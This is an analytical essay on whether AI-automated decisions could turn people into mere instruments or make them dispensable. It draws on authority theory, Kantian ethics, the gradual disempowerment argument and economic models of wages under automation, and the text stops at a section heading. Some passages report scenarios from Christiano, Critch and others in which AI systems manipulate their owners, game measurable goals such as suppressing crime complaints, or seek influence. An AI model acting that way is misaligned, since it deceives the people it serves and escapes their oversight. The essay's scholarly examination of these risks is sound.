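# Whether automating decisions with AI could make people mere instruments of systems they do not control

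## What it means to decide, to control and to be a mere instrument

An automated decision is a choice that affects someone and that software makes, or settles in practice even if a person signs it off. Welfare agencies use automated decisions to award and stop benefits, lenders use them to grant or refuse credit, and employers use them to pick applicants, set shifts and dismiss staff. In private life, people ask AI assistants what to buy, what to write and how to answer a partner's message. One worry is that the software will make mistakes. Another, which would remain even if it made very few, is that people could end up serving systems whose aims they cannot change. The most far-reaching version of this second worry is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Sceptics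 answer that people never had much control over states, markets and employers, so automation only exposes a lack of control that already existed.

To make its case, each side has to explain what deciding and controlling are, and what would make a person a mere instrument. A single welfare claim illustrates most of the difficulties.

### One claim under five arrangements

Suppose a cleaner with an injured shoulder applies for a disability benefit. Her file contains a doctor's letter and her payslips, with a three-month gap when she earned nothing. She spent those months nursing her mother, but the forms had no question about that.

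An official reads the file and decides. He has formal authority, which is the recognised right to make the decision. He also has most of the effective influence, which is how much a person's views and choices change what happens. The legislators who wrote the eligibility rules have some effective influence too. So does the cleaner, because the official can phone her about the gap and her answer may change his mind.

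If the agency buys software that ranks files by how likely each claim is to be sound, the official still decides every claim and keeps his formal authority. But the software ranks the cleaner's file near the bottom because of the gap, so whoever chose the ranking criteria now affects how long she waits and how warily the official reads her file. If he never gets to it, the ranking has settled her claim in practice, although nobody refused it.

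In the third arrangement, the software also makes a recommendation. It marks her claim for refusal, and the official must approve or reject that recommendation. Formally, he has as much authority as he had before the agency bought the software. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* how the right to decide can give someone little control. In their model, a superior has the right to decide and a subordinate proposes projects. The superior has probability E of learning enough to judge the options, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed superior takes the option she prefers. If she is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate therefore has effective control, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority, in a share (1 − E)e of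 cases.

An official in the benefits office who can study only five of the fifty files he receives each day has an E of 0.1. If the software makes a recommendation for every file, its recommendations decide the other 45, though he signs all fifty. He need not be lazy to sign files he hasn't studied, since doing so is sensible for an overloaded superior if the subordinate's aims overlap enough with her own. Aghion and Tirole count overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates.

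Two things change when the subordinate is a program. It has no career to advance, so the preferences that enter through its recommendations are those of the people who chose its data and its cut-offs. And an uninformed subordinate in the model admits ignorance and proposes nothing, which software seldom does. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, compare a radiologist, who can see that a patient has breathed during an MRI scan and will pause it, with the user of an AI system, who usually gets no sign that the system has met a case outside its range. The official in the benefits office thus has no good way to choose which five files to study. (All this is before counting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led one to reject it.)

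Fear of punishment can make formal authority as meaningless as overload can. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, software that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids is addicted. Doctors keep the right to prescribe, but those who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence and even being prosecuted.

Under the fourth arrangement, the software decides unless an official objects within, say, five days. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces an engineering scale of ten levels of automation that includes this arrangement. The scale starts with a computer that offers no help, moves through computers that suggest an action, wait for approval or allow a limited time for a veto, and ends with one that ignores the human altogether. When approval is replaced by a veto, the official keeps formal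 authority as a right to stop a decision, but an unread file now leads to a refusal letter instead of waiting. Effective influence over every file that nobody opens therefore passes to the people who configured the software.

Finally, the agency removes the official, so the software decides and the cleaner may appeal. The agency has formal authority over the first decision, which it makes through the software, and the appeal body makes the final decision. How much influence the cleaner has depends on whether she can learn why the agency refused her and pay her rent until the hearing, and a right of appeal does not itself ensure either. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that algorithms cannot give the reasons a person needs to contest a decision. That is too broad, since a program that applies written rules can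 print the rule, but it does apply to a score from a model trained on thousands of past files.

Some automated decisions can cause harm before an appeal succeeds. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) describes a hypothetical overcrowded hospital where a model classifies a patient as ineligible for emergency care. A nurse who sees the result first can override it, but if the system bars the patient automatically, even a successful appeal may come too late.

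People do not necessarily lose more control with each of the five arrangements. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions. A surgical robot can be highly automated and still give the surgeon finer control over an incision, while a land mine has little automation and allows little human control. The benefits office partly supports this view, because the cleaner has more influence under the fifth arrangement, where a tribunal hears her in person and can overturn the refusal, than under the third, where an official approved the refusal without reading her file.

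### Autonomy

Autonomy, as distinct from influence over outcomes, is a person's capacity to direct her life by her own values. Buijsman and colleagues give it two conditions. Competence covers the abilities that practical reasoning needs, such as memory, planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that the values a person acts on be her own, and not the product of distortion or illegitimate outside influence. They are mainly interested in people who take advice from AI, such as the official, whose autonomy is at stake along with the cleaner's. If he cannot tell a sound recommendation from a bad one, he lacks competence in that part of his work, even if he is competent elsewhere. Such a loss is not always bad, since people who leave sums to a calculator give up a skill but may gain more control over whatever the sums were for.

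Authenticity is harder to define. Accounts of it usually start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory of free will, which holds that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug but wish that the craving did not move him. A Pomona College course page explains that, in Frankfurt's view, the addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants. Frankfurt contrasts persons with "wantons", who do not care which of their desires moves them, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. Applied to values, this means that a value is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection.

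Buijsman and colleagues object that the endorsement may itself have been formed in a bad way. Suppose that after three years of recommendations the official has come to find any gap in earnings suspicious, and on reflection he approves of his suspicion. He passes Frankfurt's test. On a historical account, it also matters how he acquired the attitude, and they propose a minimum condition: he must in principle be able to become aware that his values have shifted, since otherwise he cannot judge whether the shift fits who he is. The condition is plausible, but on a strict reading most upbringings would fail it, because few people could say when their parents' values became theirs.

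On relational accounts, autonomy always depends on other people and on institutions. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) counts among the dimensions of autonomy a person's capacities, her exercise of them, her self-respect and the respect others show her. Respect from others is therefore part of autonomy as well as a help towards it. A cleaner whom every office treats as unable to explain herself has already lost some autonomy, and she may come to believe the offices are right. Money, law and information are preconditions for autonomy, as oxygen is, rather than parts of it.

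Laitinen and Sahlgren also hold that even someone who willingly defers to another's judgement, without forming her own, fails to exercise autonomy. How much that matters depends on the stakes. Having to stop at a red light does not really violate a person's autonomy, whereas interference with her religion is a grave violation. If relational accounts are right that nobody is autonomous alone, an objection to dependence on software must concern the terms of that dependence, not merely the fact of it.

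### Using people, and merely using them

The most familiar language for being used on bad terms comes from Immanuel Kant, whose Formula of Humanity (1785) requires people to treat humanity always as an end and "never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because people can use each other as means without doing wrong. A customer uses a baker to get bread, the baker uses the customer to get money, and neither wrongs the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives a similar example with waiters and diners, then surveys attempts to explain what "merely" adds.

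According to Onora O'Neill, a person uses another merely as a means if the other cannot consent, meaning they cannot prevent the use by refusing. This applies to muggers and swindlers, but it also seems to apply to a passerby who resuscitates a collapsed jogger, which is absurd. Consent also does not always excuse the use. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Nancy Davis, a mother knowingly agrees to become a rich man's personal slave in exchange for her children's schooling.

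For Derek Parfit, treating someone as a mere instrument is instead a matter of attitude. It means using her while ignoring her well-being and moral claims, and being ready to do to her whatever best serves one's aims. He then imagines a gangster who regards a barista this way and buys a coffee from her. The gangster's attitude is vile, but he seems to do nothing wrong in paying for his coffee. The entry concludes that treating someone as a mere instrument may be several overlapping concepts rather than one.

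These accounts fit one person dealing with another. It is less clear whether a system without intentions can use anyone, because on one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using a person means intending her presence or participation to contribute to one's end. The philosopher Christian List gives a partial answer in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He says an intentional agent needs states that represent how things are, states that encode goals, and a capacity to act on both. He argues that firms and states qualify because social scientists cannot otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and that AI systems can qualify too. If he is right, a benefits agency can literally use a claimant. But he does not extend the argument to unorganised collections of people, and a labour market, or a loose chain of agency, software vendor and data supplier, may have no goals as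 a whole.

Laitinen and Sahlgren's argument does not rely on intentions. A clock has no duty to show the time, but it ought to be such that people can tell the time from it, and clockmakers have corresponding duties. Similarly, an AI system ought to be such that it does not obstruct human autonomy, and its designers and users have a duty to ensure this. In *Artificial Intelligence*, van der Gun and Guest (2024) give a further reason not to require intent. They describe "non-intentional dehumanisation", in which a system harms people as a side effect of achieving a good goal without error.

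So it seems better to ask how a system behaves than what it intends. Parfit's definition converts fairly easily: a system ignores someone's well-being if it would produce the same result were her well-being different. Call a person merely instrumental to a system, then, when three things are true:

1. The system responds to what she contributes.
2. It does not respond to her interests or her objections.
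3. She can neither change it nor leave it.

By the third criterion, the baker's customer is not a mere instrument, because he can buy his bread elsewhere. Neither is the barista, if she can turn the gangster away. "Leave" has to mean leaving without more hardship than a person can bear, because counting mere permission to walk out would give the wrong answer in the mother's case.

Taxation is a harder case, because most people cannot escape it. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) cites Kant's view that a state can coerce people and still treat them as ends, if the coercion protects everyone's freedom. The three-part test gives the same result, as long as the state responds to its taxpayers' interests and objections. Under the paper's own, stricter standard for data governance, institutions should minimise relationships in which people are subject to the will of others without ongoing, meaningful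 and revocable consent. Responsiveness can make up for the lack of an exit under the three-part test, but not under this standard.

A drawback of the test is that each condition comes in degrees. An agency that gives way to one objection in a hundred, for example, does respond to objections to some extent. The test also describes a position that people can be in, but does not establish who, if anyone, has wronged them.

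### Instruments and the dispensable

Before her injury, the cleaner worked in a hotel where software set her rota by how many rooms she finished in an hour. Suppose the rota took no account of her shoulder, no manager would change it, and she could not afford to quit. Then she was merely instrumental to the rota. The benefits office, by contrast, would run just as well if she had never applied. She is dispensable to it, so she lacks the leverage that being useful gives.

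van der Gun and Guest treat the worker under AI supervision and the worker whom AI replaces as examples of one and the same denial of humanness. Morally that may be right. As regards power the two are far apart, because an instrument can still withhold its work. A dispensable person may live well, if law or goodwill makes the system respond to her interests, but she cannot bring that about by stopping.

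The effect of withholding work also depends on how many people do it, so it matters whom the test is applied to. If one cleaner stops, she probably loses her job. If all the hotel's cleaners stop, the hotel has no clean rooms to sell and a strong reason to change the rota. The third condition can therefore hold for each cleaner but not for the cleaners as a group. The question of whether people are mere instruments arises for a person who faces a particular decision, for a group of workers or citizens who face an employer or a state, and for humanity, which faces the economy and its institutions as a whole. The answers can differ, since a claimant can win her appeal while claimants in general lose any say over the rules. Humanity can hardly leave the system it is in, so its answer depends almost entirely on whether people can still change that system.

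## The argument that competition would gradually disempower humanity

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI safety researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competition could take away humanity's ability to change the economy and institutions it lives in, without anyone intending it. A firm replaces staff with AI because its rivals have done so, a government automates an office to save money, and a lonely person turns to an AI companion they find more patient than any friend. Each choice can be reasonable, but the researchers think that enough of them could leave humanity permanently without influence over its future, even if no AI system ever seeks power and no single advance is dramatic.

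### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, a word that researchers also apply to AI systems. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce results that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. Explicit alignment is steering by deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting. Implicit alignment is the tendency of an institution to serve people because it cannot run without their work, money or cooperation.
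3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of alignment weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

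Most of the argument depends on implicit alignment. If a hotel raises its cleaners' pay because they strike, the alignment is explicit. If it raises their pay because nobody answers its job advertisements, the alignment is implicit, since no one set out to change the hotel's behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues say that people overlook implicit alignment because they have never seen an economy or a state without it. Implicit alignment is hard to test for the same reason, and the closest historical cases are states that live on oil revenue and so need less from their citizens.

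Pensioners are a possible counterexample to the theory. Few of them do paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Proponents could answer that pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to grow old themselves and whose taxes pay for the pensions. If almost nobody worked, people without jobs would have few such allies.

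The first claim is only that institutions serve people better now than they would if they no longer needed people. The authors do not call present institutions just, and they mention human trafficking as an industry that human demand sustains.

Harmful industries illustrate the fourth claim. A cigarette maker needs chemists, lawyers and lobbyists, and some refuse to work for it. AI workers could remove that obstacle. Developers can train AI systems to refuse too, but then a few developers decide which industries get help, instead of thousands of workers each following their own conscience.

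### What institutions need people for

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and payment for labour about 60%, according to figures cited by Kulveit and colleagues. Firms therefore earn most of their money by selling to people, who pay mostly out of wages they earn because firms need their work. If AI does the work, wages shrink, households have less to spend, and producers have less reason to make what households want.

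Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. A calculator still needs someone who knows what to calculate, whereas AI may both choose the calculation and do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to speed up the shift to AI. Firms that keep people in charge decide more slowly than rivals that don't. Training a person takes years, but a firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power. Employers must provide human staff with a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but have no such obligations to software. People and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to replace people in that work.

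The argument is more speculative when applied to culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread, and until now all of them have needed human hosts. A recipe spreads because it feeds people, and an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community fails. This dependence on people limits the damage, though it has not prevented a great deal of misery. AI systems that write, recommend and answer one another's texts could keep an idea in circulation even if no human believed it.

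Their early example is Sydney, a hostile and emotionally volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the work of spreading the persona, because they found it fascinating. The case is evidence that machines can easily reproduce a cultural pattern, but not that the pattern could survive without people.

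In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) considers culture the most dangerous part of gradual disempowerment. People notice when they lose a job or when their votes stop counting, but they may not notice that AI has changed what they want. That could be true, but it is hard to refute, because people's contentment would count as a sign that AI had changed what they want. Part of the claim can still be tested with an index Sahoo proposes, which could fall even if nobody felt a loss. It would measure how far people, rather than AI systems, make and select the culture a country consumes, and how much they share that culture with one another.

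Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to do either. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can decline to enforce a rule they find cruel, so even a dictator must avoid antagonising the people who carry out his orders. AI could replace those people, and it could detect a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

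Elections might continue throughout, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Like the benefits official who signs files without reading them, voters and politicians would keep their formal authority but lose most of their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one, because the influence of one institution on another can serve any purpose. Governments regulate markets, but the tobacco industry also used its money for decades to shape laws and attitudes. Even a well-meant correction can create a new weakness, and their main example is redistribution. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and voters persuade the government to tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. This corrects the economy, but it leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the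 government later cuts the payments or attaches conditions, people cannot respond by withholding work or taxes, because they contribute little of either.

A government that protects people from harmful AI-made culture poses a similar problem, since it needs the power to decide what they may see and say. Giving voters more direct power over the government would restrain it, but would also expose it more to whatever shapes their opinions.

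These examples show that a correction can create a dependence, but not that the dependence must end badly. Courts, constitutions and rival parties also restrain governments, and their effectiveness does not depend only on citizens paying tax. The argument succeeds only if all of these restraints weaken at about the same time. The authors think this might happen, because every institution, including courts and parties, has an incentive to replace people with AI.

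### Richer, with a smaller share

People might grow richer and lose influence at the same time. Suppose, for example, that an economy produces 100 a year and pays 60 of it in wages. After widespread automation, it produces 1,000 and wages fall to 50, but the government taxes AI firms and gives people 100. People now receive 150, which is 2.5 times as much as before, but their share of total income has fallen from 60% to 15%. Two thirds of their income now depends on the government, and without those payments they would be poorer than before automation.

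Kulveit and colleagues call such a result relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of influence while staying well off. GDP would look excellent, but most spending would not come from people. At the extreme, almost all economic activity could go into building computing infrastructure for purposes unrelated to people.

Absolute disempowerment means losing the means to meet basic needs, and it could happen in the same economy without any cut in payments. Suppose food, housing and energy cost people 30 at the start, half of their income. If AI firms' demand for land and energy raised the prices of these necessities sixfold, they would cost 180, more than the 150 that people would then have. People would be unable to afford them even if entertainment had become almost free.

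The example leaves out income from capital. Owners of land, machines and shares received the other 40 at the start, and they receive 850 after tax at the end. If people own all the capital, all 1,000 still reaches people. A falling wage share therefore does not show that humanity has lost anything. Much depends on who owns the capital that earns the 850 and who controls it.

### Why wages might rise first and then collapse

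Kulveit and colleagues include a chart in which wages grow as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. Simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), inspired the chart. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can.

Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and order them by complexity. Machines can do every task below a threshold I, which rises over time, and people can do all tasks. In symbols, output is

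Y = A [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where y(i) is the amount done of task i, Φ is the distribution of tasks by complexity, and A is productivity. Below the threshold, y(i) is the sum of the capital and the labour that a firm uses for the task. Above it, only labour counts. The number σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and the authors set it below 1. A restaurant with a hundred ovens and no waiters illustrates the idea, because plenty of one task does not make up for a shortage of another.

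The following figures come from these equations with simple inputs: three units of capital per unit of labour, σ = 0.5, A = 1, and no new investment.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

Workers gain until machines can do half of all tasks, because automation frees them for tasks that only people can do. After that, too many people crowd into the remaining tasks. Once machines can do more than 75% of tasks, people start doing the same tasks as machines, and a worker earns exactly what a unit of capital earns. So wages can collapse while a quarter of all tasks still require a person.

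Investment can reverse the fall in wages. If capital triples while machines can do three quarters of the tasks, the wage rises from 1 to 4. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Under full automation, the wage in this example returns to 1 however much capital there is.

They simulate four scenarios. In the first, business as usual, there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and output and wages rise forever at roughly the pace of the past century. In the two AGI scenarios, machines do everything within 20 years or within five. Output grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the last scenario, AI takes over many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour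 scarce again.

The chart that Kulveit and colleagues use assumes full automation after a fixed time, so it illustrates what would follow from full automation but isn't evidence that it will happen. Korinek and Suh also find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even when machines could do them. Their basic model has a single representative household that owns the capital and supplies the labour, so the household gets richer even when wages collapse. Disempowerment follows only if real ownership of capital is very different from ownership in the model.

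The premise that AI will replace labour is a forecast that departs from the historical trend. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of American GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century, even as machines took over task after task. The clearest confirmation would be a fall in that share while the economy grew quickly. Rising wages would not refute the premise, because in the table above wages more than double before they collapse. Labour's share is a better early sign because it falls from the first step.

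### Useful people and unnecessary people

Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe the people of this future as unnecessary. People might become "functionally irrelevant" in the production of culture, and a state might view them as inconveniences to manage. Other passages are not easy to reconcile with this, because they describe people as useful. AI systems might turn most individuals into "a resource to be wielded in cultural battles", or exploit human energy for their own goals.

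The authors also compare people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, because both depend for food and housing on systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison seems misplaced. Cattle are mere instruments to a farmer, who feeds them because he can sell them, but the argument about the economy is that nobody would need what people have to offer, which would make unemployed people dispensable.

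Unlike a dispensable person, someone who is a resource in a cultural battle can resist by withholding something, such as her attention or her vote, but she may not want to if AI has shaped her desires. One person can be in both positions if the economy doesn't need her work but political parties still compete for her vote. As long as elections decide anything, parties gain more by persuading voters than by ignoring them, so they could go on using people for some time after employers had stopped.

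Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. AI can learn to persuade someone to vote for a candidate more easily than it can learn to help them work out whether they should. An automated police force might cut reported crime by suppressing complaints. Later, AI systems that seek influence might spread, because they would also do well in training. Christiano describes all this as the result of developers failing to make AI that tries to do what its users intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if each AI system did as its user asked.

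Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another faster than banks and regulators can follow. The companies supply people with cheap goods for years, but eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Critch tells several versions of the story, with managers losing their jobs first in one and engineers in another. All of them end the same way because competitive pressure drives the process regardless of who takes each step, so stopping one company would achieve little. Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to culture and the state.

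*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a scenario from Kasirzadeh (2025) in which many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic instability, accumulate and weaken society until some event triggers its collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that does not require a collapse, in which institutions might run extremely well without serving people.

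### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their work or freedom usually react. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. The professionals whom AI now threatens may be better at organising than the weavers were. People may also react to AI before it arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

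This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about leverage. Screenwriters could bargain because studios needed scripts. The Luddites had less to bargain with, and Jedlička grants that their direct impact was short-lived. Withholding labour only works while employers still need it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-equipped police could contain later resistance. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment might proceed gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

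His other main point is that AI will spread unevenly. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so he expects several different paths. If he is right, that would matter a great deal, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a global catastrophe, and a country whose people kept their influence could serve as a refuge and an example.

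Proponents of the argument answer that a country which held AI back would fall behind those that did not. How far behind depends on how much restraint slows growth. If it lowered annual growth from 20% to 18%, the cautious country's economy would be about 15% smaller than its rival's after ten years and about half the size after forty. People can live well in a country half as rich as its neighbour, but the neighbour could use its advantage against them. The objection is therefore strongest where treaties or nuclear weapons protect the weaker country.

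### Whether owning the machines would be enough

If people own the AI companies, the profits belong to them. In the example above, they would receive the 850 as well as the 150, and humanity could live on the income from machines' work.

Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, replies with the history of Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories, canals and railways needed capital. Yet industrialists overtook them within one or two centuries. Millidge gives several reasons. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories, and owning land did not ensure a share of the factories. Diversifying would have helped only partly, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily buy into. Index funds have the same weakness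 today, since they hold established companies. Investors also cannot predict how much a new venture will earn, so they cannot set terms that capture all of the gain, and some of it goes to whoever runs the venture.

Readers of the post raised two good objections. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. If so, the aristocracy lost power relative to others but not in absolute terms, and many people would accept that outcome for humanity. Another argued that the analogy fails if AI systems faithfully serve their owners, because that would be as if the industrialists and their workers had devoted themselves to enriching the aristocrats.

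This second objection seems right within its scope. Industrialists overtook landowners because they could keep their profits. An AI system that cannot own property cannot keep profits, so any that one human investor fails to capture go to another. Millidge's argument about leakage is explicitly about a world of independent AI agents, and humanity could avoid creating such a world by denying AI systems the right to own property.

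Legal ownership may still not give people control. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such owners have the right to decide but almost no chance of learning enough to judge.

It also matters which people own the capital. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten sets out an argument that AI would freeze today's inequality. Nobody could rise by working, everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, and all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives reasons to expect inequality to widen instead. The rich save a larger share of their income, and larger fortunes earn higher returns. He cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university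 endowments earned outsized returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. In either case, people who own no capital would have no investments to grow. Human ownership could thus preserve humanity's total wealth while most people lived on payments from the state or the goodwill of the owners.

### Whether honest AI advisers would prevent it

Another objection is that people would see this coming. If everyone had an AI adviser that really served them, the advisers would warn them that they were losing influence and suggest what to do about it.

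A warning does not help much when the problem is competition. Suppose two rival firms have honest AI advisers, and each board must choose whether to keep reviewing its AI's decisions. If both boards keep reviewing, each firm earns 10. If only one stops, it acts faster and earns 12, while its rival earns 5. If both stop, each earns 7. An honest adviser would have to tell its board that both firms would be better off if both kept reviewing, but that its own firm will earn more by stopping, whatever the other does. Both boards therefore stop, even though they know that both firms will earn less than if they had kept reviewing.

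The two firms could escape with an agreement that neither could break unnoticed. AI might help by drafting terms and detecting violations faster than human lawyers and inspectors could, although competition law may forbid rivals to agree on slowing down. The objection therefore depends on whether AI will ease agreement faster than it intensifies competition, which nobody knows. Agreement would also be harder in reality than in this example, because hundreds of firms and many governments would have to take part.

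Advisers also have limits. A company that sells advice may not want its customers to use less AI. If AI has changed a person's wishes, as Sahoo fears, an adviser loyal to those wishes has no reason to warn her. Habitually following even good advice could also weaken autonomy, a concern Krook (2025) develops.

Even a large transfer of decisions to AI need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if every realistic way back disappears, which has to be argued separately. A benefits agency that dismissed its officials last year can rehire them. After twenty years, few people may remember how to assess a claim, the paper files may be gone, and only the software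 vendor may understand the system. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make this kind of decay likely. But delegation could be hard to reverse without being irreversible, and the last of their six claims has the least support.

### What the authors would do about it

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They first propose that governments track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of new laws as a sign of whether citizens can still understand them, and AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital.

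Other proposals would limit the influence of AI. The law could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenues to support people and subsidise their participation in important sectors. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats most such limits as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. Some also have weaknesses that follow from the paper's own argument. An oversight rule is easy to satisfy with an official who approves recommendations without reading them, and a tax that supports people makes them depend on the state. Reserving certain jobs for people, as Korinek and Suh suggest, at least leaves them with work that others need, but it reduces output, by a larger share as AI improves.

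Other proposals would strengthen people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that bargain on their behalf. Sahoo would add citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, with binding authority over AI in culture. The delegates are perhaps the most promising idea, since they address the failure to agree that defeats the two honest advisers. But to keep up with other AI systems, they would have to settle many matters before the people they represent could review them.

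## The argument that people could lose autonomy to AI that serves them well

An AI delegate might bargain so well for someone that she stops checking what it agrees to. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that she would have lost something important even if every agreement was in her interest. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them, whereas Krook expects people to lose their autonomy even to AI that keeps acting in their best interests.

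The argument has four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and losing it is a harm for which no reward can compensate.
2. AI will become better than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it is irrational to decide for oneself because doing so leads to a worse life.
4. Once AI makes the important decisions, institutions will resist human ones.

If AI made their decisions, people would lose the ability to choose through lack of practice, so they could not go back to deciding for themselves even if institutions let them. Krook calls this a catch-22 in which people can either decide for themselves and live worse, or obey AI and live well as "something of a slave".

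Krook sees early signs of this in dating apps. Tinder has tested a feature that picks matches so that users don't have to swipe through profiles, and Bumble has explored letting users' chatbots date one another first. But these examples are weak evidence, since such apps have always chosen which profiles to show, and users still decide whom to meet.

### A guardian for everyone

Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a judge finds that an adult cannot manage their own affairs and appoints a guardian to make decisions in their best interests. AI would become the guardian of all humanity. The main example is the singer Britney Spears, whose conservatorship lasted from 2008 to 2021. By Krook's account, her father gained control over her money, her work, her daily schedule and whether she could marry and have children, although she continued to tour the world. In 2021 she told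 the court that she just wanted her life back.

Spears's case illustrates how bad it can feel, even for a rich and successful person, when someone else decides everything. But Spears wanted her decisions back, whereas the people in Krook's scenario hand theirs over willingly, at least at first. So the comparison supports the fourth assumption, about institutions, more than the third.

A judge deciding whether to appoint a guardian asks whether a person can manage their own affairs, not whether someone else could manage them better. Most people could find an accountant who would look after their savings better than they do, but no court makes the accountant their guardian for that reason. Similarly, AI could surpass everyone without making anyone less capable than before. The argument therefore also has to assume that institutions would start comparing people with AI instead of asking whether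 they are competent.

Some institutions might do that without a judge. If driverless cars had far fewer accidents, insurers could charge so much for human driving that few people could afford it. A lender might prefer borrowers who let software run their budgets. Routes like these seem more likely than a court order. Krook refers to a "complex web of institutional powers" but does not describe such routes in any detail.

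A person looked after by a kind AI would be dispensable rather than a mere instrument, because the system would respond to her interests without depending on her, but she still could not change the system.

### Good advice and reasons to decide anyway

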